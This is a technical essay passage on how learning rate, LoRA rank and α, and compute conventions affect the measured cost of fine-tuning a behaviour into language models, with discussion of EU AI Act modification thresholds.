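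Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The limit of one third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, equivalent to full fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. LoRA at rank 16 would reach the limit after about 7.4 trillion tokens. The 1-million-token run uses one five-millionth of the limit.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure:

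| Original model | Threshold if the original compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| Classed as posing systemic risk | a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Any other general-purpose model | a third of 10²³ FLOPs, or 3.3 × 10²² |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed figure corresponds to about 700 billion tokens. The limit would therefore be about seven times stricter if the original compute were unknown.

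The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models equally whatever their number of parameters, since modifying a larger model with the same amount of data takes more FLOPs. But full fine-tuning reaches a third of pretraining compute when it has used a third as many tokens as pretraining, so the limit depends on how many tokens the model was pretrained on. In the Commission's list, the 0.6-billion-parameter model could be fully fine-tuned on 12 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, and the 3.8-billion-parameter model on only 1.1 trillion.

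The rule determines who has legal duties and isn't a prediction of when a model will acquire a behaviour. A company could train a dangerous behaviour into a model with a few hundred examples and stay far below the threshold, or exceed it by training on ordinary text that changes little that matters for safety. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

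Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower limit for a different purpose. They estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain in a model's general performance, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They therefore recommended that the United States, under an executive order since revoked, add fine-tuning compute to a model's total when it exceeds 15% of the original. Their figure is at least based on a measured change in performance, but it concerns general ability. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute in the three families of fine-tuned models they compare, and they note that it can still have a large effect on narrow tasks.

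### Is compute worth counting at all?

Regulators like compute because it correlates with capabilities and risks and outsiders can verify it, according to Casper and colleagues, who quote Heim and Koessler. Developers can also estimate compute before a model is finished, whereas they need a model to test for dangerous behaviour. The Commission adds that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure, though it calls that figure an imperfect proxy. For acquisition costs, the practical argument for FLOPs is that, unlike a count of examples, they can be converted into processor time and money.

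One criticism is that developers can move work to where nobody counts it, such as a teacher model or a separate company. Casper and colleagues respond with itemised reports that justify every estimate and exemption. Itemising would also help researchers, because a reader who knows the token count, the method and the models that wrote the data can recompute the total under another convention.

A developer can also use less compute to train a model and more to run it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of compute to run a model can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model that is allowed to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers could therefore meet a criterion after less training than one that must answer at once, so a count of training FLOPs means little unless the test fixes how much the model may write.

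Fixed thresholds also become outdated. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold. By April 2026, Bertuzzi had reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the fallback threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown would also rise tenfold, even though such a model would acquire a behaviour just as easily as before.

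## How does the learning rate change the measured cost?

A poor learning rate can multiply the number of gradient steps a model needs to acquire a behaviour. At a fixed batch size, the examples, tokens and FLOPs all rise by the same factor, so the measurement is too high whichever unit is used.

### Too low and too high

The measured cost usually follows a U-shaped curve as the learning rate increases. At a low rate the model needs more steps to cover the same distance, and at a high rate it may overshoot so badly that it never meets the criterion.

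A toy model with only two weights, x and y, shows both sides of the U. Suppose the loss is

loss = ½(x² + 0.05y²)

This is a valley that is steep in the x direction and shallow in the y direction. With a learning rate of η, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 0.05η. Say that the model meets the criterion once both weights are within a tenth of their starting distance from zero:

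| Learning rate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed for x | 9 | 4 | 1 | 22 | 45 | 230 | never |
| Steps needed for y | 184 | 91 | 45 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 21 |
| Cost in steps | 184 | 91 | 45 | 24 | 45 | 230 | never |

At low rates, halving the rate doubles the number of steps, because y moves too slowly. At high rates, x jumps from one side of the valley to the other, and above a rate of 2 it lands further from the bottom each time. The best rate is about 1.9. A rate 5% lower adds one step, but a rate 5% higher takes about 460 steps, or 19 times as many as the best rate.

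The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* summarises the classical theory, in which an efficient rate lies between 1/λ and 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature (1 in the toy model), and training diverges above 2/λ. It also cites later work in which modern networks did best above this limit, at up to 12/λ, so the limit is less strict in practice.

The same paper includes a real curve. *Learning Rate Matters* reports the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model after LoRA training on 100,000 mathematics examples, in batches of 64, at 12 learning rates:

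| Learning rate, × 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11 | 20 | 36 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 6.9 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Five of the 12 learning rates reach a criterion of 15%, three reach 18.5%, and only one reaches 20%, so the rate must be chosen more carefully to meet a stricter criterion. Someone who tried only 2 × 10⁻⁴, an ordinary choice, would conclude that 100,000 examples were not enough to reach 18.5%.

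The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. In the same experiment, it was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for batches of 16 and 1.1 × 10⁻³ for batches of 128. With batches of 128, the model reached 20.3% at the best rate but only 15.9% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. O'Neill and colleagues found a much weaker effect in their fine-tuning runs, where the best rate rose by at most about 17% each time the batch size doubled. There is therefore no reliable rule for converting the rate from one batch size to another.

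### Why wider networks usually need lower rates

A learning rate that suits a small model may be too high for a larger one because of how the effects of many small weight changes add up. Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of n products, one for each input number, where n is the model's width. At the start of pretraining the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Standard parametrization, the usual way of setting up a network, scales the initial weights in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps the outputs about the same size at any width.

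Training changes don't cancel in this way, because each weight moves in whichever direction reduces the loss on the current batch. With Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. For a network of width n with inputs of about 1 in size, one step can change an output by about n × η. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, that is 0.1 for a width of 1,000 and 0.4 for a width of 4,000, so the wider network needs a quarter of the rate to change its outputs by the same amount.

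In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for small image classifiers changed by about a factor of ten as their width grew from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network only partly helps. The effect of the input weights, which turn each token into its initial list of numbers, doesn't grow with the network's width n, so a lower rate leaves them barely trained. Maximal-update parametrization, or μP, uses different rules for different parts of the network. With Adam, the rate for the hidden and output matrices falls in proportion to 1/n, while the rate for the input weights stays the same. The output weights also start smaller, and attention is scaled differently. μP is meant to make every layer change by a similar amount per step at any width, so that a researcher can tune a narrow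 network and copy its settings to a wide one.

Copying settings from a smaller model worked well in pretraining under μP. *Tensor Programs V* copied settings to a 40-million-parameter translation model from a version a quarter as wide. Training diverged under standard parametrization, but under μP the copied settings did slightly better than settings tuned directly on the larger model with the same compute. In another test, the paper tuned settings on a 40-million-parameter model and used them for a 6.7-billion-parameter one. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model.

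Fine-tuning is a harder case because the developer has already chosen the parametrization and trained the weights. *Tensor Programs V* warns that its method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets. It also found that settings generally transfer only above certain minimums, such as 5,000 training steps, and many acquisition runs are far shorter than that.

The best learning rate also depends on the length of the run, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that μP doesn't directly cover changes in the amount of data. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate for pretraining a 208-million-parameter model was proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.32, so a run a tenth as long would do best with about twice the rate. If larger models learn a behaviour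 from less data, their shorter runs could raise the best rate even as their greater width lowers it.

Some researchers measure the combined effect instead of relying on μP. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tuned the learning rate and batch size together for models of 50 million to 400 million parameters, and found that the best learning rate roughly halved for each tenfold increase in size. *Dobb* (2026) fitted a power law to the best rates at four smaller sizes and extrapolated it to 1.56 billion parameters. Both results are for pretraining, but the method would also work for fine-tuning.

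### Fourteen fine-tuned models

Thinking Machines did something similar for fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). The company fine-tuned 14 models from the Llama and Qwen families on a dataset of instructions and answers, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning at a range of learning rates. It then fitted a formula for the best rate:

rate = base rate × M × (2000/width)^p

M is 1 for full fine-tuning and came out at 9.8 for LoRA. The exponent p differs between the two model families but is the same for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines has no adequate theoretical explanation for the multiplier. The value it derived grows with width, which doesn't match the data.

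The article doesn't give the exponents, but a later guide, Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, puts p at 0.781 for Llama and 0.0775 for Qwen, with a base rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and M rounded to 10. Suppose a researcher tunes a model with a width of 2,048 and reuses its rate on one four times wider, roughly the step from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
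| Best LoRA rate at width 2,048 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Best LoRA rate at width 8,192 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Reused rate, compared with the best one | 3 times too high | 11% too high |

An error of 11% hardly matters, but the effect of a rate three times too high depends on how close the best rate is to the edge of stability. In the Gemma experiment, raising the rate to about three times the best one cut accuracy from 20.0% to 18.0% with batches of 16, from 20.5% to 13.3% with batches of 64, and from 20.3% to almost zero with batches of 128. A large Llama model trained at a small one's rate might therefore seem to need slightly more training to learn the behaviour, or seem unable to learn it at all.

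O'Neill and colleagues fitted the same formula to their nine Qwen and Llama models and got a different answer. They found that the best learning rate for LoRA stayed at 10⁻³ from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in both families. The disagreement over Llama may be smaller than it looks. Their three Llama models cover a twofold range of widths, over which an exponent of 0.781 would lower the best rate by a factor of only 1.7. Their grid could easily miss a change that small, because neighbouring rates in it differ by a factor of about three.

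Their coarse grid may also help explain why they found the best LoRA rate to be about 33 times the best full fine-tuning rate, instead of 9.8 times. The ratio of 33 compares two grid points (10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻⁵), and they say their data only loosely determine the multiplier in the fitted formula. Thinking Machines now says the ratio is about 10, but an older edition of its *LoRA Primer* recommended 20 to 100, depending on model size.

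Keeping the learning rate from full fine-tuning after switching to LoRA is a serious mistake, whichever multiplier is right. In the Gemma experiment, a rate ten times too low cut accuracy from 20.5% to 13.2%. A researcher who fully fine-tunes the small models but has to use LoRA for the largest could easily make this mistake, and would then overstate the training cost for the largest model only.

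Both groups also report that their formulas do almost as well as a full search. Thinking Machines puts the increase in loss at under 0.5%, and O'Neill and colleagues put the increase from using 10⁻³ everywhere at under 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of loss, equal to 1.44 bits). But a small difference in loss can mean a larger difference in cost. Thinking Machines found that loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If it fell by 0.05 nats for each tenfold increase in steps (an invented figure), making up 0.01 nats would take 10^(0.01/0.05), or about 1.6, times as many steps. A slightly wrong rate inflates the measured cost more when the learning curve is flatter.

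### Higher rates for short LoRA runs

LoRA's added term is the product BA, and B begins at zero, so changes to A have no effect on the model at first. As B grows, changes to A matter more, and the same learning rate moves the model further at each step. Acquisition runs are often short, and a short run ends before it benefits much from this acceleration, so it needs a higher learning rate.

Thinking Machines reports preliminary evidence that the best learning rate for LoRA is about 15 times that for full fine-tuning in short runs, falling towards 10 times in longer ones. The only guide to what counts as short is an anecdotal figure of under about 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues' runs lasted about 78 to 625 steps, so short training might partly explain their high ratio.

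If the figure of 15 is right, a researcher who uses a multiplier of 10 in a 40-step run has set the rate a third too low. On the left side of the U, the number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/rate, so the model would need about 1.5 times as many steps as necessary. The same multiplier would be close to right for a model that takes 2,000 steps to learn the same behaviour. A single multiplier could therefore inflate the measured cost for only the fastest learners, so it is worth trying at least one higher rate whenever a model learns within 100 steps.

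The best learning rate for LoRA can also depend on rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) examines this relationship and how it changes with the constant that scales the added matrices.

### How much a wrong rate matters

So far the question has been where the bottom of the U lies, but its width matters just as much. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, measured it in pretraining with a quantity they call learning-rate sensitivity. They trained each model at seven rates from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.3 and calculated

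sensitivity = average over the rates of (final loss − best final loss)

They cap each run's final loss at the untrained model's loss, so that one divergent run can't make the average infinite. Suppose seven runs, listed from the lowest learning rate to the highest, end 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 nats above the best loss. The sensitivity is the average of these gaps, 1.6/7, or 0.23. If the two highest rates instead leave the model 7 nats above the best loss, the sensitivity rises to 2.07, although the best rate and the best loss are the same.

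Sensitivity to the learning rate rose with model size, and it rose faster when Wortsman and colleagues added layers than when they made the layers wider. They traced part of the problem to attention. The scores that determine how much a token draws on each earlier token can grow during training until nearly all the weight falls on one of them. Without qk-layernorm, a technique that rescales the vectors used to calculate these scores, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. A model with 1.2 billion parameters that used the technique trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3, though sensitivity still rose with size.

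Several other changes reduced sensitivity. One was z-loss, a small penalty that stops the model's output scores from drifting. A longer warm-up helped, especially for larger models. Common software multiplies weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, by the learning rate, and separating the two also helped. μP kept the best learning rate steady across model sizes, as intended, but it didn't reduce sensitivity or improve the loss, so the claim in *Tensor Programs V* that μP also gives better models didn't hold in this setting.

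These 2023 results come from models trained from scratch, for 100,000 steps by default. Someone who fine-tunes an open model can change the warm-up and weight decay, but adding qk-layernorm would alter the model itself. Fine-tuning does show some sign of the same pattern. In the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues, 38 of 1,008 runs failed to improve on the original model. All 38 used LoRA at the highest rate, 3 × 10⁻³, and 16 of them trained the largest Llama model. Among the runs that did improve, those that became unstable near the end also used that rate and were mostly on larger models.

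### Nine improvements to LoRA, tested again

A poor learning rate can make equally good methods appear to differ. *Learning Rate Matters* examined this for variants of LoRA, many of whose inventors had reported clear improvements over the original. An audit of 64 papers on such variants found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together.

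The study compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA over a wide range of learning rates. On mathematics problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Tests of four of the variants on larger models gave similar results, with a spread of at most 1.81 points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

The variant called PiSSA shows how a single rate can mislead. It starts the two added matrices from the largest components of the model's existing weights, whereas LoRA starts one at random and the other at zero. For the Gemma model, with batches of 64, the results were:

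| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Each method's own best | 20.5% | 20.7% |

PiSSA looks almost 4 points better than LoRA at the lower rate and more than 4 points worse at the higher rate. When both methods are tuned, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. PiSSA probably does better at the lower rate because it starts where the loss curves more sharply. For the Qwen model, PiSSA's largest curvature at the start was about ten times LoRA's, and its best rate was about ten times lower, as the classical theory predicts.

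Two methods can end training with equal accuracy but different costs, since one could reach a criterion sooner and then level off. But the study also varied the number of training examples from 5,000 to 395,000, tuning the learning rate for each, and ordinary LoRA improved at nearly the same pace as the variants. This suggests that their costs are similar too, at least for mathematics on a 1-billion-parameter model.

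The same mistake is possible when comparing model sizes. If a small and a large model have different best learning rates, as PiSSA and LoRA do, a comparison at one shared rate partly measures how well that rate suits each model.

### Reading a cost from the middle of a run

Most training recipes change the learning rate during the run. Cosine decay, a common choice, lowers it smoothly from a peak to near zero:

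rate at step t = ½ × peak × (1 + cos(πt/T))

T is the planned number of steps. High rates early on change the weights quickly, and low rates at the end let them settle instead of bouncing around a good solution. The score often improves in this last phase. A model that first meets the criterion at step 600 of a planned 1,000 might therefore have met it by step 400 in a run planned to end there. The 600 steps are still an upper bound on the cost, but they may be well above the minimum.

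Because of decay, the cosine schedule moves the weights only about half as far over a whole run as a constant rate would, assuming every step pushes in the same direction. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are almost at the peak rate, so they move the weights about twice as far as a run planned for 100 steps. For a behaviour that depends mainly on how far the weights move, the first 100 steps of the long run may do better than the complete short run.

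O'Neill and colleagues found both effects when they repeated some of their 8-billion-parameter Qwen runs with a constant learning rate. At 10⁻⁴, which is too low for LoRA, the constant rate gave a lower loss in all six comparisons, by 0.018 nats on average. At 10⁻³, their recommended rate, cosine decay gave a lower loss in all six, by 0.045 nats on average. This 0.045-nat difference is more than five times the gap they found between LoRA and full fine-tuning in their smallest model.

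The constant-rate runs at 3 × 10⁻³ ended 1.7 to 5 nats above their own best checkpoints, though a checkpoint from the middle of a run sometimes looked competitive. A researcher who counted the first crossing in such a run would record a behaviour that the model was about to lose. Canale's rule that the model must still meet the target at the next checkpoint would catch some of these cases.

A shared schedule affects models of different sizes unequally. Suppose every model has a planned run of 1,000 steps, and the largest meets the criterion at step 100 and the smallest at step 900. The learning rate is then at 98% of its peak for the largest model, which has had almost no benefit from decay, and at 2% for the smallest, which has had nearly all of that benefit. Giving each model a planned length close to the number of steps it needs would make the comparison fairer, but finding that length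 takes several runs.

With a constant learning rate, researchers don't have to choose the length of a run in advance, because every checkpoint is also the end of a complete shorter run. Thinking Machines trained at constant rates without warm-up, then took the lowest loss any rate had reached at each step. The resulting curve may follow a high rate early and a lower one later. A researcher can read the cost for any criterion from this curve. This is close to the definition of acquisition cost as a minimum over recipes, but it leaves out any reduction from a final period of decay.

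## How does LoRA rank change the measured cost?

If the rank is too small, a model needs more examples and steps to learn, even at the best learning rate. At common ranks, LoRA's arithmetic per token barely depends on rank, so FLOPs rise by almost the same factor as the number of examples. The rank needed depends on how much the model has to learn. Almost any rank may be enough for a latent ability, but a large body of new facts may need a higher one.

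### What a fixed rank holds fixed

At rank r, LoRA trains r(d_in + d_out) parameters for a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. If both equal the model's width n, this is 2rn parameters, compared with n² in the full matrix. Doubling the width at the same rank therefore doubles the number of trained parameters per matrix and halves their ratio to the full matrix's parameters.

Larger models also tend to have more layers. The table assumes that the number of layers doubles with each doubling of the width:

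| | 1B, width 2,048 | 8B, width 4,096 | 64B, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters per matrix at rank 16 | 65,536 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| Share of the matrix at rank 16 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Rank that keeps the share at 1.6% | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Rank that keeps the total number trained the same | 16 | 4 | 1 |

A researcher who reports "the same LoRA settings at every size" has usually fixed the rank, but not the number of trainable parameters or their share of the model. The number matters most for whether the adapter has room for what the model must learn. A thousand new facts contain the same information whatever the model's width, so at a fixed rank, a larger model's adapter has more room for them.

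### Where the learning curves separate

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, on one dataset of instructions and another of reasoning problems. It searched for the best learning rate at each rank, so a badly chosen learning rate can't explain the differences.

At high ranks, the learning curves nearly matched full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, they followed the same line at first and then fell behind, sooner for smaller ranks. The loss kept falling after that, but each further improvement took more steps. When Baseten (2025) replicated this on clinical notes, ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning.

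Rank changes the measured cost only if the criterion lies beyond the point where the learning curves for different ranks separate. For example, a model might reach 80% after 500 examples at both rank 1 and rank 64, but need far more examples at rank 1 to reach 95%.

In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines found no such separation. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the same peak performance at rank 1 as with full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model, training progressed almost identically at every rank tested when each used its best learning rate.

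### How much fits in an adapter

Thinking Machines explains these results by capacity, using an earlier estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the figure for adapters directly. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 304 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 400. The researchers added sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising.

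For a very small model with 2.2 million parameters, they found:

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Rank-1 adapters on Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.2 and 2.0 bits per parameter, and both figures were still rising when training stopped. Two bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable, slightly cautious estimate for models of this size, but Tan and colleagues did not measure larger ones.

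A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 6 million bits. The supervised rows below assume answers of 500 tokens and about 1 bit per token, which is Thinking Machines' rough figure for memorising typical text:

| Training run | Information, at most | Share of the rank-1 adapter's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' 320,000 episodes of mathematics | 320,000 bits | 5% |
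| As many episodes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had | 5.3 million bits | 88% |
| 10,000 supervised examples | 5 million bits | 83% |
| 100,000 supervised examples | 50 million bits | 830% |

A rank-1 LoRA has more than enough capacity for the reinforcement-learning run in the first row. For the last row, rank 9 would be enough to memorise every answer.

The supervised figures overstate what a model needs, because it can learn a behaviour without memorising its examples. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. It stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems under supervised training, and about 57 under GRPO, a common policy-gradient method. (This leaves out whatever it learned about addition in general.)

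However, the capacity figures come from very long training. After 16,000 steps, the small model's adapters and full fine-tuning had stored 14% to 34% less than after 256,000. Many acquisition runs last only a few hundred steps, so a model may have enough capacity for a behaviour and still not learn it in that time.

Spare capacity also doesn't help if training never supplies the information. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes in a set of training questions. Supervised training stored 92% of the codes' information. GRPO stored none, and a higher rank would not have helped, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded for one. Even for the codes that appeared most often, at most 10 of 1,536 attempts were right.

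A fixed low rank can also distort the trend across model sizes. Rank 1 gives the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 550,000 trained parameters, which can store about 1.2 million bits. Suppose a behaviour requires 2 million bits of new information. At rank 1, that would exceed the Qwen model's capacity but fill only a third of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's. The Qwen model would learn more slowly because it lacked room, so the number of examples needed would seem to fall more steeply with model size than it should. Small models are also more likely to lack the ability altogether, so they may have to store more in less room. Rank 4 would give the Qwen model room for more than 4 million bits, enough for the behaviour in this example.

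### Attention layers and large batches

The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many researchers followed it. This choice can inflate the measured cost of training a behaviour. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on attention alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights. Adapting attention as well as the MLP layers brought no further gain.

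The number of trained parameters doesn't explain why attention-only LoRA does worse. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MLP-only LoRA at rank 128 did better than attention-only LoRA at rank 256, although it trained slightly fewer parameters (240 million versus 250 million). Capacity is only part of the explanation, because attention-only LoRA also learned more slowly on small datasets. Thinking Machines suggests that the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on what the model learns early in fine-tuning, so leaving them out changes the direction of training.

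Tan and colleagues found the same ranking with random tokens, which contain no language to understand. In their smallest model, adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when applied to MLP layers and 2.03 when applied to attention layers. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53, both at a learning rate of 10⁻³. When the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻³, the MLP adapter stored about the same amount but the attention adapter stored nothing, so part of the gap may be due to the choice of learning rate.

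LoRA also does worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising the rank doesn't help. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that the gap grew with batch size and didn't depend on rank. With batches of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank during training. LoRA probably falls behind because a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a researcher looking for the recipe with the lowest cost can mostly avoid the problem. But switching to LoRA for the largest model and raising the batch size at the same time will inflate that model's measured cost.

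### How rank and learning rate are coupled

LoRA adds (α/r)BA to each matrix, and BA is a sum of r simpler products, each formed from one column of B and one row of A. After the first step, each product has changed by the same amount on average. Their sum therefore grows with r, and dividing by r gives an average that doesn't grow with r. This is why Thinking Machines, which kept α at 32, saw almost identical learning curves for different ranks early in training. From rank 4 to rank 512, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two.

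Many researchers don't keep α fixed. One common rule sets α = 2r, which makes the multiplier α/r equal to 2 at every rank and removes the division. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* works out what follows. Write s for the multiplier, n for the width and η for the learning rate. When A starts at random values and B at zero, as is usual, a step changes a wide layer's output by an amount proportional to

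s × r × n × η²

To keep this change the same size, the learning rate η must be proportional to 1/√(s × r × n). If s is 1/r, the rank r cancels. If s is constant, the best learning rate is proportional to r^(−1/2), so quadrupling the rank halves it.

Experiments on language and image models broadly matched both predictions. With a constant multiplier, the best learning rate fell as rank rose, apart from one tie between ranks 16 and 64. With a multiplier of 1/r, the best learning rates for different ranks were usually within a factor of two of each other.

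Suppose that the multiplier is constant and that a model needs 200 steps to learn a behaviour at any rank, provided the learning rate is right. A researcher tunes the rate at rank 16 and keeps it for the other ranks:

| Rank | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate, × 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rate used, compared with the best | half | the same | twice | four times |
| Steps measured | about 400 | 200 | more than 200, perhaps never | probably never |

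Rank makes no difference to this behaviour, but rank 16 looks ideal because the researcher tuned the learning rate at that rank. Smaller adapters seem too weak and larger ones seem unstable. In the paper's experiments with a constant multiplier, doubling the best learning rate could badly damage training or make it diverge.

The same mistake can affect a comparison of model sizes. If a model is four times wider and the rank stays the same, the formula halves the best learning rate. If the researcher also quadruples the rank to keep the share constant, with α = 2r, the best learning rate falls to a quarter of its original value. The rule for width is less certain than the one for rank. It implies an exponent of 0.5, but Thinking Machines' fits gave a higher exponent for Llama and a much lower one for Qwen.

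When B started at random values and A at zero, with s = 1, however, the best learning rate didn't depend on rank and was close to the best rate for full fine-tuning in most of the models tested. This setup could help a researcher who can fully fine-tune every model except the largest, because switching to LoRA would no longer require a tenfold change in the learning rate.

### Is α just another learning rate?

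It might seem that raising α would do the same job as raising the learning rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that it doesn't. When a step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, the product changes by

BΔA + ΔBA + ΔBΔA

With an optimiser such as Adam, ΔA and ΔB are each proportional to η, so the first two terms grow with η and the last with η². The first two move the model in a direction that reduces the loss, but the last is a side effect of changing both matrices at once and may move it in any direction. A higher learning rate makes the last term larger relative to the other two, whereas a higher α scales all three equally.

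The paper tested this by fine-tuning Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters over many combinations of rank, α and learning rate. As α increased, the best learning rate fell and so did the lowest loss, especially at high ranks. At the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, the best α grew roughly with the square root of the rank and was at least 256 in all four settings. The paper concludes that LoRA seems to need a tenfold higher learning rate only because people set α too low.

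Thinking Machines agrees that α and the learning rate aren't interchangeable, but it couldn't improve on α = 32 and its other standard settings. The two groups used the same model family and datasets, so the disagreement is hard to explain. The √r rule also conflicts with the formula above, which would keep α the same at every rank if the learning rate is fixed. Until someone resolves this, α belongs in the sweep along with the learning rate, because ranks that look equally good at α = 32 might not be equal at a higher α, since the high ranks had more to gain.

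### Why did extra parameters hardly help Zhang and colleagues?

In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues concluded that adding LoRA parameters is ineffective. They fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter models at seven ranks from 4 to 128 and fitted the same kind of law as before, with the number of adapter parameters P in place of model size:

L = A / (P^z × D_F^y) + E

The exponent z came out very close to zero. But y is small for LoRA too, and for a fixed loss the number of examples needed scales as P^(−z/y). The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents:

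| Task | z | y | Loss above E, rank 128 against rank 4 | Examples needed, rank 128 against rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −0.0017 | 0.081 | 0.6% higher | 8% more |
| English to Chinese | 0.0044 | 0.025 | 1.5% lower | 46% fewer |
| Summarisation | 0.00022 | 0.030 | 0.1% lower | 3% fewer |

An effect that looks negligible in loss cuts the number of examples needed for Chinese by 46%. Exponents this small could easily be noise, so the figure is only a reason not to assume that no effect on loss means no effect on cost.

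The simplest explanation for the weak effect is that even a rank-4 adapter had enough capacity for the training data. It has about 2 million trainable parameters in these models, enough to store about 4 million bits. The LoRA runs used at most 100,000 examples. If a translation averages 30 tokens, those examples contain 3 million answer tokens, or about 3 million bits. This fits Thinking Machines' finding that the curves for different ranks coincide until an adapter reaches its capacity.

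The learning rate may also have held back the higher ranks. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.01 for all their LoRA runs, and their formula for the adapted weights, W + BA, doesn't divide by r. If their code also left out the division, the best rate would scale as r^(−1/2), making it about 5.7 times lower at rank 128 than at rank 4, the study's default. However, they describe LoRA as stable when they added parameters, which is surprising if the rate was nearly six times too high. They also used Adafactor, and the r^(−1/2) rule assumes a different optimiser. They adapted both attention and MLP layers, so a poor choice of layers can't have held back the higher ranks.

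Capacity therefore seems the better explanation, but a sweep of learning rates at rank 128 would be needed to rule out the other.

### When a hundred parameters are enough

Even a rank-1 adapter can have far more parameters than necessary if the ability is already latent. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it trains about 3 million parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training between 1,000 and some tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gain recovered across several tasks, model sizes and model families.

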